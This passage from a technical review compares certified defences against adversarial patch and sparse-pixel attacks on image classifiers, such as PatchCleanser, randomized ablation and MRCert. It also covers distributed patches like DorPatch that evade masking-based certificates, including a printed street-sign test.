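The fastest version takes almost no more time than having no defence, and it certifies more images than the smoothed vision transformer, which reached 38.2% at less than one image per second in the same comparison. But it is also the most sensitive to larger patches, because its groups are seven full-height vertical strips, each 32 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can lie across two strips, so each mask has to hide two, and the two masks needed for a certificate can hide four of the seven. A patch more than 65 pixels wide can touch four strips, so two masks can hide all seven and leave the network nothing to classify.

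Two separate 32-pixel patches require four masks of two strips each, which is again enough to hide everything, so the fastest version cannot certify any image against them. When Xiang and colleagues tested two patches, they used a version with 49 square groups. Four masks hide at most 16 of these, or about a third, so certificates are still possible. Against a single patch, the strips certify 44.2% of the images at 190 images per second, and the squares 46.8% at 158. A defence can therefore gain speed and certify almost as many images in the standard test with one small patch, yet be unable to certify any against two.

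### Warnings alongside labels

PatchCleanser returns a label for every image, but the user can't tell whether a particular label has a guarantee. Adding the alarm from Minority Reports would not help much, because PatchCleanser recovers the right label mainly when the first-round predictions disagree, which is when the alarm would sound.

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by running PatchCleanser next to a voting defence. It returns PatchCleanser's label and adds a warning if the two defences disagree or if PatchCleanser falls back on its most common label. To prevent the second warning for certified images, CrossCert changes PatchCleanser to put every first-round copy through the second round, including those with the most common label.

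For each image and patch position, CrossCert works out which wrong labels each defence might produce. If no position could make both defences produce the same wrong label without a warning, any attack that changes the label must trigger a warning. The guarantees are nested, so the published figures for 2% square patches on ImageNet divide the test images into five groups.

| Share of images | Guarantee for every permitted patch |
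|---|---|
| 39.5% | The right label, without a warning |
| 18.3% | The right label, possibly with a warning |
| 5.3% | Either the right label or a warning |
| 18.6% | None, although the label is right when there is no patch |
| 18.2% | None, and the label is wrong even without a patch |

PatchCleanser alone would leave 24.0% of the images with a correct clean label but no guarantee, so the second defence reduces that group by about 5 points. But in the same experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that ViP, a pure detector based on a vision transformer, certified 74.0% of the images for detection, compared with 63.2% for CrossCert. CrossCert adds the guarantee in the first row of the table, that an attacker can neither change the label nor cause a false alarm.

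That guarantee requires certificates from both defences, so it has the limits of both vote counting and masking. The tests used single square patches covering 1 to 3% of the image. Against several separate pieces, the voting defence would lose its certificates first, because each additional piece affects many more votes.

### One round of masks

CertMask, by Lyu and colleagues, uses only one round of masking and reports 75.5% certified accuracy against a 2% square patch on ImageNet, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. It places its masks so that any permitted patch is hidden by k different masks, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the predictions for all the masked images agree, it returns their label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label, on the assumption that those k predictions came from the masks that hid the patch. Otherwise, it returns the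 most common label.

The paper's four theorems establish when a mask hides a patch, how many masks are needed to hide every patch k times, and how close the chosen layout comes to that minimum. None of them proves that the rule for choosing a label returns the right one, and it may not. Suppose six masks hide the whole patch, and the classifier correctly labels those six copies of the image "dog". A seventh mask hides most of the patch, which is enough to make it harmless, so the classifier labels that copy "dog" too. It labels the remaining copies "cat". No label appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns "cat".

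No rule for counting one round of predictions can always determine the label if the attacker can control every prediction in which part of the patch is visible, as these proofs assume. For example, the six copies with masks over location A might get the label "dog", the six with masks over a distant location B "cat", and all the others "fox". This result could come from a photograph of a dog with a patch at A or a photograph of a cat with a patch at B. PatchCleanser's second round separates the two cases by adding more masks to the "dog" and "cat" copies.

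One round is enough for detection, though, and CertMask's reported 75.5% looks like a detection result. It is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports certified with a similar vision transformer, and CertMask's smaller masks could explain the difference. The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1% unless someone supplies the missing proof.

The claimed saving in time is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues compare a cost proportional to the number of masks with PatchCleanser's, which can grow with its square. However, the number of masks is not the same. For a 32-pixel patch, CertMask uses 48-pixel masks, and its formula gives

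⌈3 × 224 / 16⌉ × ⌈2 × 224 / 16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176

masks, where 16 is the difference between the widths of the mask and the patch, and 3 × 2 = 6 is the required number of masks over each patch. PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions for a typical clean image and at most 1,296 under attack.

The results for large patches conflict. The paper reports about 66.8% certified accuracy for patches of up to 130 pixels, but also a steady fall in accuracy as the masks grow, from 76% with 40-pixel masks to 62% with 120-pixel masks. A 120-pixel mask cannot hide a 130-pixel patch, so the defence would need larger masks, and accuracy should then fall below 62% if the trend continues. Lyu and colleagues attribute PatchCleanser's steeper decline to random masks that large patches are more likely to escape, but PatchCleanser's masks are not random. A formula sets their size and position so that no patch within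 the assumed size can escape.

For several patches, Lyu and colleagues extend their guarantee only to pieces that lie close enough together for one mask to hide them all.

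## Guarantees against scattered pixels

Voting on vertical bands can fail to give a certificate if an attacker can change six well-separated pixels, and masking works only if the defender knows how many patches to expect. A certificate against sparse attacks that holds for any r changed pixels also holds for any number of patches with at most r pixels in total, so the defender doesn't need to know the number of patches in advance.

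### Keeping a few random pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proposed a defence with three steps:

1. Choose k of the image's d pixels at random, keep them and hide the rest.
2. Classify the result with a network trained on such copies.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and return the label with the most votes.

If k is small, most copies contain none of the changed pixels. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels from d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid all r changed pixels. The chance that a copy keeps at least one changed pixel is therefore

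Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

The attack does not affect the vote of a copy that contains none of the changed pixels. It can raise or lower a label's share of the votes by at most Δ. A label with share p on the clean image therefore keeps its majority if p − Δ is greater than one half.

Suppose an image has ten pixels and each copy keeps two. One changed pixel gives Δ = 1 − 36/45 = 0.2, so the label needs more than 70% of the votes to be certified. Two changed pixels raise the requirement to 88%. With three, Δ is 0.53, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the label.

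A real image has far too many possible copies to try them all, so Levine and Feizi estimated p from 10,000 random ones. Each certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence. The certificates from bands and masks don't depend on chance.

The table shows their best results. The median certified radius is the largest r for which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the right label.

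| Dataset | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels | 0.7% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels | 0.03% |

Choosing k involves the same trade-off as choosing the width of a band. On MNIST, clean accuracy rose from 90.3% with 20 pixels to 98.8% with 100, while the median radius rose from 3 to 8 and then fell to 4.

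The certificates are conservative. An attack on 275 MNIST images had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the defence, about four times the certified median of 8. The true median number of pixels needed lies between 8 and 31.

On ImageNet, a better network could at most roughly double the median radius, from 16 pixels to 34. With 1,000 pixels kept, Δ passes one half at 35 changed pixels, so even a perfect classifier could not certify a radius above 34. Among images certified for the right label, the median was already 33, a radius that requires more than 98% of the votes. The overall median is lower mainly because 39% of the images had no certificate for the right label.

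### The price of withstanding 2%

The usual test size of 2% is 1,003 pixels on a 224 by 224 image. If the attacker can scatter these pixels, the condition p − Δ > 1/2 limits how much of the image each copy may show.

| Pixels kept, of 50,176 | Chance of keeping a changed pixel | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | more than 68% |
| 20 | 33% | more than 83% |
| 34 | 49.7% | more than 99.7% |
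| 35 | over 50% | no certificate possible |

The classifier can therefore use at most 34 pixels, or 0.07% of the photograph, and with 34 pixels it would have to classify nearly every copy correctly.

When the same 2% of pixels form one square, a defense can let the classifier see far more of the image. Against a square 32 pixels wide, voting on vertical bands allows bands up to 80 pixels wide, which contain 17,920 pixels. The usual 19-pixel-wide bands contain 4,256 pixels each, and the winning label then needs about 73% of the votes. Randomized ablation could keep only 12 pixels without needing a larger majority. PatchCleanser's two masks leave at least 42,000 pixels visible.

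The limit of 34 hardly depends on the resolution. When k and r are small compared with d, Δ is close to 1 − e^(−kr/d), so a certificate requires kr/d, the average number of changed pixels in a copy, to be below about 0.69. If 2% of the pixels are changed, this allows about 34 kept pixels on an image of any size. CIFAR-10 images are small enough that many can still be classified from so few pixels. Levine and Feizi's defence labelled 68.4% of the test images correctly with only 25 of the 1,024 pixels in each copy. On ImageNet, its accuracy was only 52.8% even with 500 pixels.

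### Better bounds and better estimates

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, sought a better proof that could certify more pixels from the same votes. They required the winner's share to exceed the runner-up's by more than 2Δ. Because every true share is a whole number of copies divided by C(d, k), they could also round the estimated shares in the defender's favour.

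Their main result is that their radius can barely be improved. For a defence that returns one label, it is the largest possible without assumptions about the network that classifies the copies. For any larger number of changed pixels, some network would produce the same votes on the clean image, but an attack could change the winning label or force a tie. For a defence that returns several likely labels, the radius is within one pixel of the largest possible.

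The rounding made a negligible difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because C(d, k) is enormous. A more careful statistical estimate of the vote shares helped more. The older method counted every vote not proved to belong to the winner as a vote for one rival. Estimating each label's share separately raised certified accuracy against five changed pixels from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet.

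The tightness result also means that no better analysis of the same votes can raise the 34-pixel limit. Beyond that limit, a network that mislabeled every input containing even one changed pixel would no longer have a majority of correct votes. Real networks are rarely so fragile, but a proof can use this only by examining the network or changing how the votes are produced.

### One vote for each pixel

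Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the pixels into T non-overlapping groups and train a separate small network on each. Each network casts one vote, so a changed pixel can affect only one vote. If the winning class leads the runner-up by g votes, the attacker must change more than about g/2 pixels to overturn the result.

The certificate involves no sampling, and a prediction needs only T network evaluations instead of up to 100,000. With 115 groups on CIFAR-10, certifying an image took 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for Jia and colleagues' version of randomized ablation. Training took about ten times as long, because each group needs its own network.

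Spreading each group's pixels evenly over the image, rather than choosing them at random, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points. The method also adds a run-off in which every network votes for one of the two leading labels, so networks that first voted for another label still affect the result. The run-off raised the median radius from 11 to 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST.

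At a radius of 13, each CIFAR-10 network receives about nine pixels, and clean accuracy is 62.4%. At a radius of 10, the best median radius for randomized ablation, clean accuracy is 75.0%, compared with 64.7% for randomized ablation.

High-resolution images are still harder to defend when their pixels are split into disjoint groups. To withstand 1,003 scattered adversarial pixels, the winning class would need a lead of at least 2,006 votes, which requires at least 2,006 networks. With that minimum number, each network would receive about 25 of the image's 50,176 pixels, and every network would have to classify the image correctly.

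### Counting the pixels outside a box

A classifier that does not vote can use the whole image. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) introduces one such classifier, Box-NN. It stores labelled boxes, each giving a permitted brightness range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted range, and Box-NN returns the label of the nearest box.

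Changing one pixel changes the distance to each box by at most one. The margin is the distance to the nearest box with another label minus the distance to the nearest box, so it shrinks by at most two. The label is safe if the number of changed pixels is less than half the margin. For example, if an image of a 7 is 20 pixels from the nearest "7" box and 47 from the nearest box with any other label, the margin is 27 and the certificate covers up to 13 changed pixels.

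The table compares median certified radii, with shares of the image in brackets. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the medians for Jia and colleagues' method.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 8 (1.0%) | 16 (2.0%) | 7 (0.7%) |
| Jia and colleagues | 10 (1.3%) | – | 10 (1.0%) |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | 12 (1.5%) | – | 13 (1.3%) |
| Pal and colleagues | 13 (1.7%) | 22 (2.8%) | – |

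Box-NN has the largest radii on the two simple datasets, but the voting methods certify more images when the attacker changes only a few pixels. Pal and colleagues found the boxes hard to train on more complicated data. A box compares each pixel with a fixed range, which suits centred digits and clothes much better than photographs whose subject may appear anywhere in the frame.

They also prove that a robust classifier exists whenever images of different classes differ in enough pixels. The 34-pixel limit therefore comes from random sampling, and does not show that scattered changes to 2% of a photograph must defeat every classifier.

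### Examining the network itself

Interval bounds can also cover scattered pixels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing r pixels changes a first-layer unit's output by at most the sum of its r largest absolute weights. Chiang and colleagues used this limit for the first layer and ordinary interval arithmetic for the rest, which avoids going through the possible patch locations one by one.

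| Certified accuracy | 1 pixel | 4 pixels | 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, interval bounds | 96.0% | 90.8% | 86.8% |
| MNIST, randomized ablation | 90.3% | 79.1% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, interval bounds | 40.0% | 31.2% | 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, randomized ablation | 68.6% | 61.3% | 45.0% |

On MNIST, interval bounds certified 91.5% of images against a 2×2 patch and 90.8% against any four pixels, so letting the pixels be anywhere lowered certified accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. The method works best with small, fully connected networks. With a convolutional network, certified accuracy fell from 90.8% to 75.9%. The bound assumes the attacker can use all r pixels against every unit at once, and in a convolutional layer with small filters, a few pixels cover most of a unit's inputs.

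Exact verification avoids such overestimates but takes much longer. A verifier called CoVerD covers all possible choices of t pixels with larger sets, checks each set, and splits the ones that fail. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) speeds up these checks by accounting for the fact that only t pixels in each larger set can change. Its bound adds up the t most harmful pixel contributions instead of all of them, which made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

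On CIFAR-10, the new bound alone was too loose even for one changed pixel, and it verified none of the 61 images that an exact method had shown to be robust. The comparison of bounds covered at most six changed pixels, and the full verifier had up to five hours per image on eight graphics cards. The verifier gives a definite answer about an existing network without sampling or hiding pixels, but it needs too much computation to certify photographs against stickers.

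### Sparse guarantees in place of multi-patch guarantees

The case for using a sparse guarantee against several patches is strongest on small images. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 24 changed pixels, or 2.3% of the image. The range for the patch defences covers the eight possible rectangles of 24 pixels.

| Defence | Arrangements covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
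| De-randomized smoothing | One rectangle of known shape | 0% to 72.7% |
| BagCert | One rectangle of known shape | 43.1% to 60.2% |
| Randomized ablation, Jia and colleagues | Any 24 pixels | 37.3% |
| Disjoint groups, Hammoudeh and Lowd | Any 24 pixels | 41.6% |

The disjoint groups come within 1.5 points of BagCert's result for its worst rectangle, and their guarantee still holds if the attacker splits the patch into 24 pieces. The disjoint groups fall much further behind BagCert if the patch is certain to be a compact square. Against a 5×5 square, BagCert certified 60.0% and the disjoint groups 41.0%.

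On ImageNet, the tradeoff is poor. Randomized ablation's median radius of 16 pixels covers sixteen separate dots or a single 4×4 sticker, but not a 5×5 sticker. Four 16×16 stickers contain 1,024 pixels, far more than any of these certificates cover. Most of the protection is also irrelevant to stickers, because an attacker who edits the file can alter 1,000 isolated pixels, but printed pieces stuck on an object alter clumps of pixels.

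A certificate for groups of pixels would fit that attacker better, and recent work has only begun to supply one. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) still requires all changes to lie within exactly one patch region. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, do allow several. They divide the image into fixed groups and let the attacker alter any k of them, changing each by at most ε in Euclidean distance. To avoid trying every choice of groups, they replace the limit on number with a limit on the total change:

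sum over all groups of ‖change in the group‖ ≤ kε.

Every permitted attack satisfies this condition, so the proof remains valid. On a small MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the method verified 91 of 100 images against changes to one group of four pixels, and 80 against changes to ten groups. Ignoring the limit on the number of groups reduced both counts to 70.

These results are still far from a guarantee against stickers. That test used an ε of 0.1, but turning four black pixels white is a change of 2, twenty times as large. Each proof ruled out only one wrong label, and the largest network had three hidden layers of 100 units. A patch that crosses the boundaries of the fixed groups also counts as several groups.

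Randomized ablation can be adapted to groups of pixels without changing its formula. A 224-pixel-square image contains 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and each copy can keep a few random blocks instead of random pixels. A 16-pixel square overlaps at most four blocks, so four such squares affect at most 16 blocks. The table lists how much of the image each copy could show if the attacker controls about 2% of the image, which is the same in every row. The third column is for a majority of about 73%, as in the usual test with 19-pixel bands.

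| Attacker's pixels | Copies keep | Pixels visible, 73% majority | Pixels visible, perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-pixel square | A vertical band | 4,256 | 17,920 |
| Four 16-pixel squares | Random blocks | 768 | 1,792 |
| Any 1,003 pixels | Random single pixels | 12 | 34 |

At the same majority, allowing four separate squares instead of one reduces the visible area to less than a fifth, but allowing pixels to be placed anywhere reduces it to about 1/350. The block certificate would also cover any attack that touches at most 16 blocks, including 16 isolated pixels. It would certify many photographs only if a network can often recognise an object from three blocks, which together show 1.5% of the image.

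## Distributed patches that survive masking

PatchCleanser's guarantee no longer holds when an attacker uses more pieces than the defender allowed for, but the attack may still fail because each mask hides some of the pieces, and a patch can stop working once part of it is hidden. To beat a masking defence in practice, a patch must be too spread out for one mask to cover, and the part left visible must still fool the classifier.

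A simple model shows how these two properties are related. Suppose a patch has n pieces of equal effect, which together push the classifier towards a wrong label with strength P, and the classifier gives way when the push reaches T. If masks hide h of the pieces, the attack still works as long as

P(1 − h/n) ≥ T.

A mask that covers a compact patch hides all of it, no matter how strong it is. A patch split into 30 evenly spread pieces needs P to be at least 11% above T to survive a mask over three pieces, and at least 25% above T to survive two masks that together cover six pieces. A patch with no strength to spare (P = T) fails as soon as a mask covers one piece, however widely the pieces are scattered. Real networks do not simply add up the effects of separate pieces, but the experiments below fit this pattern.

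### Scattered pieces with and without strength to spare

*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a patch made of many pieces that keeps working when part of the image is hidden. The attacker has full access to the classifier but does not know which defence protects it. The smallest piece measures 7 by 7 pixels, so a patch covering 3% of an ImageNet photograph can have about 30 pieces.

The tests used 1,000 photographs that the network labelled correctly before the attack, so accuracy starts at 100%. The network was a ResNet that PatchCleanser's designers had trained to tolerate masks. The table gives the percentage of correct labels when each patch covers 3% of the image. The last three columns differ in the size of the largest single patch that PatchCleanser's masks are built to cover. LOAP uses a compact patch and also searches for its most damaging position. RP2 is the method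 Eykholt and colleagues used to design the stickers on their stop sign.

| Attack | No defence | Masks for 3% | Masks for 6% | Masks for 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, one piece | 6.2 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 86.3 |
| LOAP, one piece | 4.7 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 86.4 |
| RP2, separate pieces | 0.0 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| DorPatch without resistance to masking | 4.7 | 86.7 | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| DorPatch | 4.4 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

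The patches in the last two rows both consist of scattered pieces and are about equally strong against an undefended network, but the one that does not resist masking did no better than a compact patch. RP2 was the strongest attack on the undefended network, yet PatchCleanser restored the right label on more than half of the images.

How evenly the pieces were spread made little difference to accuracy. When He and colleagues dropped the requirement that the pieces spread evenly but kept the resistance to masking, accuracy stayed between 9.0% and 10.9%.

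Enlarging the masks from the size for a 3% patch to the size for a 12% patch raised accuracy by 7 percentage points against RP2 but by only one point against DorPatch. By PatchCleanser's formula, the smaller masks are 69 pixels wide and hide 9.5% of the image, or about three of 30 evenly spread patch pieces. The larger masks are 102 pixels wide and hide about six.

When the patch share increases to 12%, an attack can still work with part of its patch hidden. With masks built for a 3% patch, accuracy against RP2 fell from 56.4% to 16.7%, and accuracy against DorPatch fell to 1.0%. Accuracy against LaVAN was still 76.2%, although a square patch covering 12% of the image is about 78 pixels wide, too large for a 69-pixel mask to hide completely. PatchCleanser therefore often works outside its guarantee, as long as hiding most of the patch is enough to stop the attack.

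The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. At a 3% patch share, PatchCleanser kept 98% accuracy against LaVAN, 77.7% against RP2 and 13.2% against DorPatch. DorPatch could also make the classifier predict a label the attacker chose. In a separate ImageNet test at the same patch share, it did so for 91.0% of the images, with or without PatchCleanser, but these targeted patches altered the images almost four times as much as the untargeted ones.

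A second research group, Khalili, Park and colleagues (2025), found the same weakness. In *SuperPure*, they report that PatchCleanser has 0% accuracy against DorPatch on ImageNet, compared with 58% for their own defence, which has no certificate.

PatchCleanser can use several masks at once, but He and colleagues allowed for only two pieces and ran only the first of its two rounds because of the number of predictions required. Accuracy against a 3% patch rose from 10.2% to 16.3%, and against a 6% patch from 1.2% to 3.1%. The second round might have recovered more labels, since it can return a label that only a few masks produce. However, two masks 69 pixels wide still leave at least four fifths of the image visible, including most of the pieces.

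### Defences without a certificate

Local gradient smoothing and digital watermarking might cope better with separate pieces because they do not depend on one mask covering the whole patch. He and colleagues tested both on ImageNet, using a DenseNet and patches covering 3% of the image.

| Defence | No attack | LaVAN | LOAP | DorPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.4% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 96.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 35.9% |
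| Digital watermarking | 90.9% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 19.6% |

Both defences scored higher against DorPatch than PatchCleanser, which scored 10.2% on a different network. Smoothing did best because DorPatch's pieces tend to lie in detailed parts of the photograph, where people are less likely to notice them but the defence darkens more. The pieces also resemble the continuous structures of natural images, and smoothing kept 75.5% accuracy when they did not. He and colleagues expect that moving the pieces to smoother areas would weaken the defence further but reduce visual quality.

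Smoothing scored higher under the two compact attacks than with no attack. The rescaling step probably explains this. A patch with extreme contrast raises the maximum gradient in the image, so natural edges count as weaker and the defence darkens them less.

These figures are upper bounds, because He and colleagues did not adapt the attack to either defence.

Another option is adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. He et al. used DorPatch to attack two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that had no other defence. One was trained on faint changes to every pixel, and the other on squares of 11 by 11 pixels, each covering about 12% of the image.

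| Network and training | 1.5% patch | 3% patch | 6% patch | 12% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 10.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Wide ResNet, faint changes | 70.7% | 57.3% | 31.4% | 13.0% |
| ResNet-110, ordinary | 11.9% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-110, rectangles | 64.7% | 29.6% | 7.0% | 0.9% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal against small patches, although neither network had trained on distributed ones. Training on a compact rectangle covering 12% of the image gave almost no protection against a distributed patch covering the same share. The network trained on faint changes did better at every size, but the two networks differ in structure, so the training may not be the only reason. The table also does not show any loss of clean accuracy, because He and colleagues attacked only images that each network had labelled correctly. They expect that training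 on DorPatch itself would work better but take a lot of computation.

### Printed signs and unfamiliar networks

He and colleagues also tested printed patches. They chose two street-sign photographs that PatchCleanser labelled correctly and could certify, printed them and fixed them to a wall. They then cut out the pieces of a patch covering 12% of each picture and stuck them on. The pieces looked like green stains around the edge of the sign. They filmed the result with a phone from 0.4 and 0.7 metres away, in different lighting and at angles of up to 30 degrees, cropped the frames and classified 1,000 of them.

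| Defence | No attack | Camouflaged compact patch | DorPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Masks for 3% | 100% | 91.4% | 2.4% |
| Masks for 6% | 100% | 90.4% | 1.4% |
| Masks for 12% | 100% | 66.4% | 2.1% |

The test shows that a distributed patch can survive printing, cutting and photographing. It is weaker evidence of how often this would work, because the thousand frames come from only two objects, both flat pictures seen from less than a metre away. The patch was also four times as large as in the main digital tests. A real sign seen from a moving car would be harder to attack.

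An attacker without access to the network is much less likely to succeed. Patches covering 6% of the image, made for a DenseNet-121, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 45.3% of the time. Almost all patches made for the ResNet itself would probably have worked, since its accuracy in the main test was only 0.8% at that patch size. He and colleagues regard keeping the network secret as the best general protection for now. But a 45.3% success rate is still high, and an attacker could use several networks to make patches that transfer better. The experiment did not measure transfer to a network protected by PatchCleanser.

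### Wrong labels that pass the check

PatchCleanser certifies a test image by checking that the network gives the right label under every pair of masks. He et al. ran this check on attacked images, using the predicted label instead of the true one. They counted how often the label was wrong but stayed the same under every pair of masks. The table shows the results for DorPatch on ImageNet.

| Patch share | Masks for 3% | Masks for 6% | Masks for 12% |
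|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 49.8% | 44.9% | 38.1% |
| 6% | 80.9% | 69.7% | 57.6% |
| 12% | 87.1% | 83.1% | 75.8% |

With a 3% patch and masks built for 3%, PatchCleanser gave the right label for 10.2% of the images, a wrong label that passed the check for 49.8%, and a wrong label that failed it for 40%. Wrong labels caused by compact patches, or by DorPatch without resistance to masking, never passed. Those caused by RP2 passed in at most 5.5% of cases.

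The check tests only whether the classifier's predictions agree across the masked copies of an image, so it cannot distinguish an attack that survives every mask from an untouched photograph.

| Photograph | Labels under single masks | Label returned | Check on pairs of masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | All "stop" | "stop" | Passes |
| One compact patch | A few "stop", the rest "speed limit" | "stop" | Fails |
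| Scattered pieces that survive masking | All "speed limit" | "speed limit" | Passes if pairs of masks also leave the label unchanged |

He et al. conclude that the certificate creates false trust. They argue that attacks like theirs can evade every certified defence that relies on the patch being confined to a limited area. Their experiments support this for PatchCleanser, the only certified defence they tested. Its check passed about as often on attacked images as on clean ones, and in most settings more often, so a user who treated a pass as proof of a correct label would be badly misled.

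The theorem still holds. Xiang and colleagues state it for a clean image with a known label and for patches that at least one mask can cover. DorPatch meets neither condition, since no mask covers all its pieces and the check ran on already altered images. Xiang and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to guarantee the result for "individual images in the wild". Their certified accuracy estimates how many photographs a permitted attack cannot affect, but it does not show which labels to trust once the system is in use.

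He and colleagues found no error in the proof, but they showed that its assumption of a single contiguous patch matters in practice and that an attacker can violate it with printed stickers. The assumption is still in use. In their traffic-sign defence of November 2026, Saxena and colleagues leave PatchCleanser's masking procedure unchanged and define the attacker as controlling one contiguous region and nothing outside it, even though they cite the stop-sign stickers as an example of such an attack.

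### Certifying a photograph of unknown origin

A deployed system needs a certificate it can compute from the photograph it receives, without a true label. Zhou and colleagues credit this idea to Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "sky", to every pixel. The defence makes several copies of the image, each showing a different set of columns, fills in the hidden parts with a generative network, and decides each pixel's class by a vote across the copies. If a patch can affect at most two of five copies and all five agree, three correct votes would remain after any attack on that image. On ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, an average of 46% of the pixels were both correct and certified against a 0.5% patch.

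This calculation uses only the predictions. It can also vouch for an image that already contains a patch, because the relation between a clean image and a patched one works in both directions. If an attacker turned x into x̂ by repainting one permitted region, then repainting the same region can turn x̂ back into x. The clean original is therefore in A(x̂), the set of images that one patch can produce from x̂. If a certificate shows that the defence D returns the same label for everything in A(x̂), then

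D(x̂) = D(x),

so the attacker has not changed the label. The label can still be wrong, because the defence may mislabel the clean image too.

The same reasoning applies to PatchCleanser's check, since the proof works for any label that the classifier returns under every pair of masks. The missing true label is the less serious of the two problems with He and colleagues' images. If an image contained at most one permitted patch, passing the check would show that the patch had not changed the returned label. With DorPatch, the clean original differs from the attacked image in about 30 places and is not in A(x̂), so the argument does not apply.

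Detection certificates are weaker still, because they apply only if the clean image would have passed the check, and an operator who has only the camera's photograph cannot know that. *PatchCensor* (2021) compares a vision transformer's predictions under different single masks. The paper acknowledges that an attacked image can pass when the network makes a mistake on the copy without the patch. It uses the share of clean images without a certificate as an upper estimate of this risk, which is about 31% for 2% patches on ImageNet. Clean images can also pass with the wrong label. In the same test, 75.9% of them passed the check, and 91.4% of those had the right label.

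### Certificates for images that already contain a patch

*MRCert* (Zhou et al.) proves that if a clean image passes the pair-of-masks check, any patched version that changes the network's prediction will fail it, even when the attacker stays within the threat model. Let x be the clean image and x′ the patched one. One of the masks covers the patch, and under that mask x and x′ are identical, so the network gives x′ the original label. This disagrees with its prediction for x′ without a mask, so x′ fails the check. PatchCleanser still returns the right label for x′, but it cannot certify that label.

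Using more masks in the same way does not solve the problem. A version of PatchCleanser that allows for two patches protects a clean image against both, but it still requires the classifier's predictions on the masked copies to agree, which they cannot do if the image has already been attacked.

A voting defence can certify an attacked image if the winning label leads by more than 2Δ votes, where Δ is the largest number of votes a patch can change. The attack may already have reduced this lead by 2Δ, so the clean image needs a lead of more than 4Δ to guarantee a certificate after any attack. With 19-pixel bands and a 32-pixel patch, that is more than 200 out of 224 votes. Zhou and colleagues tested the voting part of CrossCert against 32-pixel patches on ImageNet. It certified 41.2% of the clean images, but only 12.1% were guaranteed to remain certified in every patched version.

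*MRCert* keeps the higher accuracy of masking by treating clean and patched images differently:

1. If the network gives the same label without masks and under every pair of masks, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same when any two more masks are added. If there is one, return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks whose label stays the same when any two more are added. If there are such masks, return their label without a certificate.
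4. If all this fails, return the label of the unmasked image, again without a certificate.

The first step is for clean images, the second for images with one patch, and the third for images that may contain two or more. To certify a label from the first step, the defence checks that the label stays the same under any three masks. To certify a label from the second step, it checks that the label stays the same under any three masks in addition to the first. It needs these four masks because the image already contains a patch and the certificate has to allow for another. One mask hides the existing patch, one hides the possible new patch, and two test whether the label is stable.

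If a clean image gets the right label under every choice of four masks, *MRCert* guarantees the right label and a certificate for that image and for every version with one permitted patch. PatchCleanser requires the same condition to protect against two patches, so certifying images that have already been attacked is about as demanding as defending against a second patch. On ImageNet, 38.7% of clean images met the condition for 16-pixel patches, and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches.

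Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 random images with real patches and compared *MRCert* with PATCHCURE. The last row includes only images that the undefended network mislabeled.

| Patched ImageNet images | MRCert, 16 pixels | PATCHCURE, 16 pixels | MRCert, 32 pixels | PATCHCURE, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 62.4% | 67.6% | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| Right label and certificate | 44.2% | 12.8% | 24.8% | 0% |
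| Right label and certificate, where the patch had fooled the network | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% | 0% |

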